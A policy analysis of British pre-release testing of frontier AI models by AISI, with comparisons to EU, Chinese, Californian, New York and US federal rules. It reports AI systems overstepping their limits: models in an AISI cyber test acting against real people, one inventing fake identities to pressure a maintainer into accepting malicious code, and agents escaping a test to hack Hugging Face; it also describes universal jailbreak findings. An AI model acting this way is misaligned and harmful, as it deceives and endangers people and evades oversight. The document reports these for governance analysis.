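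A few days later, at Labour's party conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said the minister was overstating the legal position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, which is different from being forbidden to train. Even if Narayan had been right about training, his argument would not address release, because the leading developers train their models abroad and sell access to them in Britain.

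### "Do not release the system"

On 12 October, Narayan took a much harder tone in a speech at Imperial College London. He warned that a major cyber attack on Britain, like a recent one on Australia's health systems, was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). He promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The accompanying announcement included the message quoted earlier, that developers should not release a system whose risks they could not control.

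That message had no legal force, and it left the developer to decide whether its own controls were adequate. Sixteen companies had already made a similar but more detailed promise at Seoul, where they agreed to write down their thresholds in advance. The message had some political use, because a company that released a model against AISI's advice would find it harder to claim it had not been warned.

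Narayan (2026) opened the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* by saying that Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills achieved little until 1833, when the government created a factory inspectorate with just four inspectors. Narayan concluded that laws need expert institutions behind them, which is true and a fair argument for AISI. But the act of 1833 also gave the inspectors the power to enter mills and enforce the rules. AISI had over a hundred technical experts but no equivalent powers.

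The speech also gave a newer reason for not relying on domestic law: developers distribute capable models openly across borders, so no country can deal with the problem alone. Burnham made the same argument when he set out his four principles on 30 November, and *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he wanted a G20 deal in 2027. The next day, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) noted that Labour was still refusing to commit to new laws. Reynolds rejected mandatory testing within the week.

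### Why did no bill arrive?

Ministers have never published a full explanation, so any answer has to combine what they said with press reports and some guesswork.

**Closeness to US policy.** Britain publicly sided with the US in Paris and renamed its institute a few months before the Americans renamed theirs. Press reports based on unnamed sources say ministers held back the bill to stay in line with Trump, but ministers gave other reasons in public. Any claim that American officials asked for the delay would be pure inference. Closeness to US policy fits early 2025 best as an explanation. By July 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report that Byrne read to Narayan, Burnham's team was acutely worried about a US-centred model of "unfettered tech boosterism". There was still no bill, although the White House had by then set up its own voluntary scheme for access before release, so a British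 testing law would have looked less provocative than it did a year earlier.

Labour's wish for AI investment is well documented. Liz Kendall, who followed Kyle as technology secretary, told MPs in December 2025 that "my No. 1 priority is growth" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025). Asked how to measure global leadership, she suggested following the money. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also found that the government's approach had focused on the benefits for growth, though it credited ministers with important steps on national security. But a government can want investment and still require tests. The evidence that the wish for investment led ministers to avoid mandatory testing comes from the same anonymous reports from 2025, in which officials feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That fear is plausible,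 because American companies that might have to submit models for testing were also among those that benefited most from Britain's "AI growth zones", areas where the government speeds up permission for data centres.

**Changes of government.** Britain had three prime ministers between the Bletchley summit and the end of 2026, and Labour appointed two technology secretaries before abolishing the post. The reorganisation of July 2026 probably caused a delay of several months, but it cannot explain the first two delays, because Starmer was prime minister and Kyle was technology secretary throughout both.

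**Uncertainty about what to legislate.** There is good evidence for this explanation. The planned bill grew from a short measure on testing into a broad one that included copyright, and then disappeared. Breese found politicians torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harms that AI was already causing, which call for different laws. The technology also made drafting harder. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that a testing rule would have to specify whether it covers only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. But ministers could have legislated without resolving all of this. Kyle's original plan, to make companies keep the promises they had already made, avoided most of these questions.

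**Fear of losing access** to advanced models comes closest to a reason that a minister gave on the record. Narayan told MPs that Britain had kept its access through capability, not statute, and that they should judge any change by whether it put that access at risk. British politicians had reason to worry. In the same hearing, Byrne said that the US had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models. That week, researchers told Parliament that the UK could not count on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

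Those warnings, however, were mainly about whether Britain could use the best models, whereas Narayan was defending AISI's ability to test them. A company forced by law to cooperate might help AISI less, for example by sending only what the statute listed and no longer letting its engineers talk freely to the testers, or it might delay a British launch. Narayan did not say that any developer had threatened either, or explain why a company that already handed over its models willingly would stop once the law required it.

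## What did voluntary testing in the UK achieve, and where did it fall short?

AISI achieved a good deal through voluntary testing, and Narayan's argument for leaving it without legal powers depends on that record. AISI's testers found serious weaknesses in leading models, and developers fixed some of these weaknesses before launch. But AISI received some models late and others not at all. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American officials had tested them.

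### Which models AISI saw before release

The total of over 30 models comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, and covers two years of work. It includes models that had already been released, some of them open-source, and AISI did not say how many it had tested before release. According to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, the first results AISI published, in May 2024, came from publicly available models.

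Published tests and statements give a partial picture of who cooperated.

| Developer | Models AISI is known to have tested before release | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Mythos 5.1 (2026) |
| OpenAI | o1 (2024), GPT-5 (2025), GPT-5.5 and apparently GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Unclear for models launched in late September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), which AISI received after release |
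| Microsoft | None announced, but it signed a testing partnership in May 2026 | Unknown |
| Amazon, Meta, Mistral, xAI | None announced | Unknown |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | None announced | AISI has published tests of all three developers' open-weight models |

AISI may have run other, unannounced tests. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary", because of commercial and security sensitivities. That is a fair reason to withhold information about an unreleased product, but a weak one for models released months ago. Without this information, Parliament cannot work out what share of frontier models reached AISI in time for pre-release testing.

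AISI and the developers also seldom disclose how long the testers had. Charnock and colleagues reported one of the few figures on record, about a week for outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025.

### What the testers found, and what developers changed

Some of AISI's findings are warnings about what models can do. In one study, people with no scientific background tried to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. In the trends report, AISI also estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 it had shortened that estimate to five months, a figure Narayan (2026) gave to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*. Developers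 cannot fix results like these, but ministers and hospitals can use them to judge how fast they need to improve their defences.

The safeguard tests led to more direct changes. AISI's red team, which attacks systems to find their weak points, looks for "universal jailbreaks", attacks that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. The team found one in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, but the attacks were getting harder to find. With one leading model, an expert needed 10 minutes and an already public trick to get answers to requests about biological weapons and similar dangers. With another, released six months later, it took over seven hours and a new kind of attack.

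AISI can't take all the credit for that, because the companies had built their own new filters and training methods. Biology is also among the best-defended subjects. AISI found much less progress elsewhere, and simple, widely known attacks still worked on some recent models.

From May 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards by trying to break them, first on ChatGPT Agent and then on GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models, unreleased versions of the safeguards and the chain of thought of the monitoring model that screens conversations. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, and the company responded by fixing faults, retraining filters and changing how it enforced its rules. Anthropic described a similar exchange that September, in which it restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place.

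OpenAI still released GPT-5 with a known weakness in its safeguards. In the model's system card, the document describing its tests, OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found several ways past the model's refusals. OpenAI's monitor caught most of the resulting answers, but one attack got past every layer of protection, which OpenAI wrote was "being patched". OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack on the real product would have set off many warnings and lost their account. That may well be right, but OpenAI did not need anyone else to accept this argument before releasing the model.

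AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 covered capabilities and safeguards. In one capability test, the model had to take over a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. It was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed this one in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

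The red team then spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and sent AISI a new version, but a configuration fault in that version prevented AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model without any outside confirmation that they did.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the government's annual accounts, report that AISI found "dozens" of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests across all developers. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has mostly kept the details within government and the companies. This helps keep working attacks from people who would misuse them, but it also means outsiders cannot count how many vulnerabilities the developers fixed before launch, fixed later or left unfixed.

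### A test that reached real people

AISI's worst known failure came during its own testing in July 2026. It was running a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

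AISI reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found ten in which a model had acted against real people or organisations without permission. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In one run, Mythos 5 invented several online identities to pressure a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer did not accept the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but conceded that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

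Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs. That is about one run in five, a high rate that a government would want to know about before launch. But Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 in June, and AISI found the behaviour afterwards, by accident, in a test designed to measure hacking skill. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access as standard in its cyber tests and has tightened the security of its test systems.

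OpenAI also had an accident in July, when its agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what the reporting requirements for such incidents were. AISI had published an account of its own accident within a week, but no general law required developers to do the same.

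### Missing models in 2024

The first complaints about access came within six months of the Bletchley summit. In April 2024 Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models without letting AISI test them first, and that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch models AISI had not seen. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to early access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected to companies having to go through burdensome procedures in every country.

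In May, the Commons science committee took the reports seriously enough to ask the next government to name any developer that had refused access, as Rowe describes in *MPs on AI*. But Computer Weekly makes clear that the committee was relying on Politico and had not established the facts itself. AISI had announced in February that pre-release testing had begun, so it had some access. However, it published no results from pre-release testing of a named model until November, which fits the claim that most companies were holding back.

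That May, *Safety first?*, a blog post by the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance and that AISI needed statutory powers. AISI's access then improved without those powers, and it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart before their release. But the two institutes published their findings about four weeks after Claude's launch and two weeks after o1's, so customers could not use the results to decide whether to wait.

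### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind, the most cooperative company in 2024, was at the centre of the main dispute of 2025. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers on 25 March, and to everyone with a free account within days, without publishing any safety results at the time. It published a short model card 22 days after the launch and a fuller report on 28 April. The company mentioned outside testers in that report but did not name them.

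In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it had made at Seoul, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Companies at Seoul had promised to publish information about risks and to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments played in testing. Google DeepMind told *TIME* magazine that it was honouring its commitments and that AISI had tested the model, but confirmed that it had given AISI the model only after releasing it on 25 March.

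Google's head of product for Gemini had earlier explained the missing report by calling the March version "experimental". The company planned to publish a model card when the finished product launched. Releasing an experimental version first is a reasonable way to develop software, but it is a poor reason to delay a safety report on a model that hundreds of millions of people could already use.

Google DeepMind had a better defence on the narrower question of AISI's access. The signatories could fairly say the company had breached the spirit of Bletchley, but both summits' promises were worded too loosely for them to cite a specific clause it had broken. Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to its next major model, Gemini 3, that autumn and signed a wider research agreement with the institute in December. The criticism may have contributed to these steps, though the company has not said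 so.

### Chinese open-weight models

In February 2025 the government promised that AISI would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and AISI has done so for several Chinese models. In July 2026 it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and judged that it trailed the leading American closed models.

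None of these developers had a published agreement with AISI, and AISI has not reported receiving any of the three models before release. Because the weights are open, AISI staff can download each model and remove its refusals without the developer's help, which gives them deeper access than they often get from a company that cooperates. But they can do this only once the weights are released, when everyone else can do the same.

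### How the White House interrupted access in 2026

Less than eight weeks after Narayan defended the voluntary system to MPs in July 2026, Anthropic released a model that AISI had not tested.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had launched three days earlier, and US officials worried that a flaw might let users bypass its safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The US later lifted the restrictions, but the order had shown that the US government could end foreign access to a model overnight, and its wording was broad enough to include AISI's staff.

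On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber security and life sciences with relaxed safeguards, and offered it only to approved American organisations. Anthropic gave the model to American bodies similar to AISI but not to AISI itself, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. OpenAI was still cooperating, and AISI tested its GPT-6 Astra that same week, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

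On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's cyber director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that neither company had confirmed, when asked, whether AISI saw those models first.

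The White House reversed its request in October. The *Telegraph* reported the change on 11 October, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), described it as a softer American stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it was 40 days. The reversal let the companies share models with AISI again but did not give AISI a right to receive them.

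This episode weakens the argument that AISI's skill was enough to secure its access. AISI was no less skilled in September than in July, and no one has reported that either company complained about its work. It lost access because a third party with power over the developers intervened.

### Would more money have helped?

AISI reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025, and Stan cites Bloomberg's description of it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. It had grown from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff. In 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $91 billion on capital investment, mostly servers and data centres, which is roughly a thousand times AISI's budget.

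The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because Alphabet was paying for the machines that train its models and run them for billions of people, whereas AISI only has to test models that others have built. A better comparison would be between AISI's budget and what developers spend on testing for dangerous capabilities, but they don't publish that figure.

Still, the gap in resources matters. AISI pays less than the companies that compete for its staff, and it needs a lot of computing power because AI agents often do better when they can work on a problem for longer. In 2026, AISI showed that raising the usual limit on computing power changed how capable a model appeared to be. A tester with a small budget may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model. But a larger budget would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1.

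### No access, late access and ignored findings

People who call the voluntary system a failure often conflate three complaints that need different remedies: that AISI didn't get a model, that it got the model too late, and that the developer was free to disregard AISI's findings.

An access duty is the obvious answer when a developer refuses to hand over a model. It would have helped in 2024, when companies selling to British customers apparently saw little reason to provide access quickly. It would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations and a duty tied to release in Britain would not have applied. Even a broader duty would have left the company facing a conflict between British law and a request from its own government. The duty could formally apply to a Chinese developer that publishes weights online and has no British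 business, but AISI would most likely still get the model only when the public did.

Preventing **late access** requires a deadline. Google DeepMind did give AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the company could have complied with a law that merely required access. The law would have to require access before the first public release, whatever the company calls that release, and set a minimum time for testing. The GPT-5.5 case shows that the deadline should also cover repairs. If OpenAI had been obliged to wait until AISI could test a working copy of the final safeguards, the configuration fault would have delayed the release by a few days, and AISI would have known whether the fix worked.

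Neither rule would stop a developer from ignoring the findings. There is no public case of a company releasing a model after AISI told it not to, but AISI does not issue verdicts on release. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested up to the end of 2025, and none of those discoveries is known to have stopped a launch. Many of the launches may have been reasonable, since a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to find is less dangerous than one that takes ten minutes. But the developer made that judgement each time, and only an approval requirement or a power to halt a release would give it to someone else.

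A duty to publish AISI's main findings by launch day would be a milder remedy. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI reported that in simulations the model attempted unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

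## What have other governments required?

Of the governments with a large AI industry or market, only China made companies obtain official clearance before offering a general-purpose chatbot to the public, and its tests mostly concern the content of the chatbot's answers. The European Union requires developers to test their most capable models, and its officials can restrict a model that worries them. California makes large developers publish a safety policy and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The US federal government asks for early access to models, but no general law entitles it to that access.

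### The European Union: test first, report by launch day

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can add models that fall below that line. The 2026 Claude models that fell below California's threshold may well have exceeded the European one.

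A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. That can happen during training, so officials should know about a model well before its launch. The developer must then evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to break its safeguards. It must also reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. This is a testing duty on the six-rung ladder. Launching an untested model of this kind would be illegal in Europe, but in the UK it would at most breach a voluntary commitment.

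The act leaves most of the detail to the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber attack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

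The code also requires signatories to send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time they release a model. The report sets out the test results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. A company acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days late, provided the AI Office has an interim report. Signatories promise not to release a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, but they write the criteria themselves, as they did after the Seoul summit.

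None of this requires a developer to get approval before release. For example, the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, could finish its tests, send its report to the AI Office in the morning and start selling the model in France that afternoon. The AI Office does not have to reply. If it read the report a week later and found it alarming, French customers would already be using Heron.

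### What the AI Office can do, and has done

The AI Office's position became much stronger on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. The Commission can now demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or if officials suspect a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. It can order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn. It can also fine developers, including for refusing access, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

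Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The notification rule should alert officials in time to request an evaluation, but developers do not have to wait for one to start or finish before launching. The EU therefore requires developers to give access when officials request it. Officials can also halt a release, but they will probably use that power only after the model has launched. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

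The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The UK's AISI had a stronger testing team that year, with over a hundred technical staff and years of practice in finding weaknesses in models, but it lacked the Commission's legal powers.

The AI Office began enforcement by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies, with questions on safety, security and copyright. The Commission is not known to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers.

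The harder cases involve accidents inside the companies. A regulator with a right to incident reports still has to make sure that companies send them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described such incidents as the first test of the new regime.

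The EU requires checks before sale for AI systems with certain high-risk uses, such as recruitment, though companies can often do the checks themselves. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed those rules to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It did not add a requirement that general-purpose models pass a check before release.

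British firms that sell frontier models in the EU must follow all these rules, and British users may benefit from tests done to meet EU requirements. But the UK government has no right to see the reports. It also has no equivalent of the notification rule, so ministers could first learn of a new model from its launch announcement.

### China: permission first, mainly for content

China has required clearance since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the rule covers almost any chatbot open to the mainland public.

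The Chinese process, whose name translates as "filing", works much more like a licence than a formality. The company sends its assessment to the regulator's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and details of its training data. Officials test the model themselves and can require changes. The file then goes to the national regulator, and the company can launch once it is registered. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. Developers of apps that run on another company's registered model follow a simpler procedure.

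A technical standard sets out the tests. The first version, published in February 2024, lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system
- discrimination
- commercial wrongdoing, such as stealing trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, including their privacy
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice

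A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. It must test the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. In a second test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. A third test checks for excessive caution. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of harmless questions, including ones about Chinese politics and history. These are clear pass marks, which no Western frontier law has. Pass marks are much easier to write for content than for dangerous capabilities. An examiner can mark an answer about a historical event in a minute, but needs specialists and far more time to work out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

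Catastrophic risk receives little attention by comparison. The 2024 standard directed companies to watch for longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it set no test for them. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control at more length, but is not binding. Heron could probably pass the Chinese tests if it refused the political questions they require it to refuse and avoided offensive remarks, because none of the tests involves attacking a simulated water plant.

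The rules also apply only to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, so they exempt internal deployment and products sold only abroad. They may not cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights, because that is not obviously a service. This gap matters to Britain because Chinese open-weight models are available there, and registration in China does not show that anyone has tested them for the dangers AISI looks for.

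The regulator enforces its rules. It said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign, whose targets included services that had skipped registration. It can order a company to suspend a service, and other laws on cyber security and data provide for fines. The UK has nothing comparable for chatbots. Its closest equivalents are the approval rules for self-driving cars and higher-risk medical devices.

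### California enforces promises

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has imposed the publication duty described earlier. Large developers also give state officials summaries of internal risks, but the public sees little of them because the California Legislature exempted both the summaries and reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The law applies these penalties to companies with revenue above $500 million, so a single fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue and would probably worry such a company less than bad publicity.

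The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. OpenAI denied it. The group replied that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release (Fortune, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and tell the truth about it. The dispute shows a weakness of holding companies to their own commitments, since vague commitments are harder to enforce.

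California's largest case so far concerns the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) also links the case to the lack of safeguards behind the hack.

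No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The harm the state complains of happened during development and testing, so even a strict approval requirement for releases might not have prevented it. Bonta seems to have drawn a similar lesson, because in early December he and a state senator introduced a bill to slow the development of AI with what they called "speed limits" (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

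Other states and countries are watching how California implements its law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance across the US and abroad. The UK has not taken even this first step. If a developer publishes a safety policy and then ignores it, no British official has a specific power to enforce it.

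### New York wrote a release ban, then dropped it

New York came closer than any other US state to forbidding dangerous releases. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to complete certain steps before deployment, starting with a written safety protocol. Developers would not have needed the state's approval; they would have judged the risk first, and the state would have had to prove them wrong afterwards. But a company could have broken the law by releasing a model that was too dangerous, even if its own policy allowed the release.

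Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before and after signing the act. The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The ban disappeared, as did the compulsory outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

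The remaining requirements take effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains in detail how it assesses catastrophic risks, how it uses outside assessors and how it takes the results into account when deciding whether to deploy. The developer must also publish summaries of its assessments no later than the release, so people outside the company may have no chance to read them first.

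New York is stricter than California in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system at the developers' expense and can make rules requiring further reporting.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the costs. This resembles a licence, but the act gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, major owners and contact details, and need not mention any test. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is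 a very small sum for a developer of this size.

New York also copied California's computing threshold, so its law will miss the same highly capable models. A British law that used the American wording would miss them too.

### Washington asks for early access

Federal testing in the US began with agreements much like AISI's, and it too relies on developers' consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release reviews in May 2026, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI looks mainly at cyber security, biological risks and chemical weapons.

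The White House began to plan a more formal process that spring, after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. CyberScoop reported that a draft executive order would have given the National Security Agency, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models for security risks. Companies could still have declined to take part.

President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount that David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, called Trump that morning and passed on fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and give China the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also reportedly opposed the order, while OpenAI reportedly supported it (SiliconANGLE (2026)).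 Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other pro-Trump figures on the right had asked the president to make testing mandatory.

The companies' objection to 90 days had some substance. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the order, conceded that a participating laboratory would release its models later than one that stayed out, and they questioned whether CAISI had the resources. They cited the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who noted that six models were released in a recent three-month period. At that rate, a 90-day review of every model would mean about six reviews running at once.

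Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June, less than two weeks after the postponement, WBOC reported. Under the text of the White House order, the 30 days of early access end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports generally describe the 30 days as coming before public release, but officials could have a model for longer than a month before the public gets it. The order concentrates on cyber attack, and a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerous in biology might not count as a "covered frontier model".

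The order gave officials 60 days to design the scheme. According to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026), the review process and the definition of a frontier model were still unclear in late July, and observers doubted whether participation would really be voluntary. They had good reason to doubt it, because the government had disclaimed any licensing power and then, within the month, forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market by other means. Companies that know this may find it hard to decline a request for access.

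An official told CBS News that the framework was final in August (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published it on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check whether developers were doing what they had agreed to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued in October that the US should ask AI companies for evidence that others could verify, rather than accept their assurances on faith.

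Trump then obtained further voluntary commitments on safety practices, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord's four points emphasise independent audits and internal controls. Its supporters described it as "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but legally the US was still relying on self-regulation.

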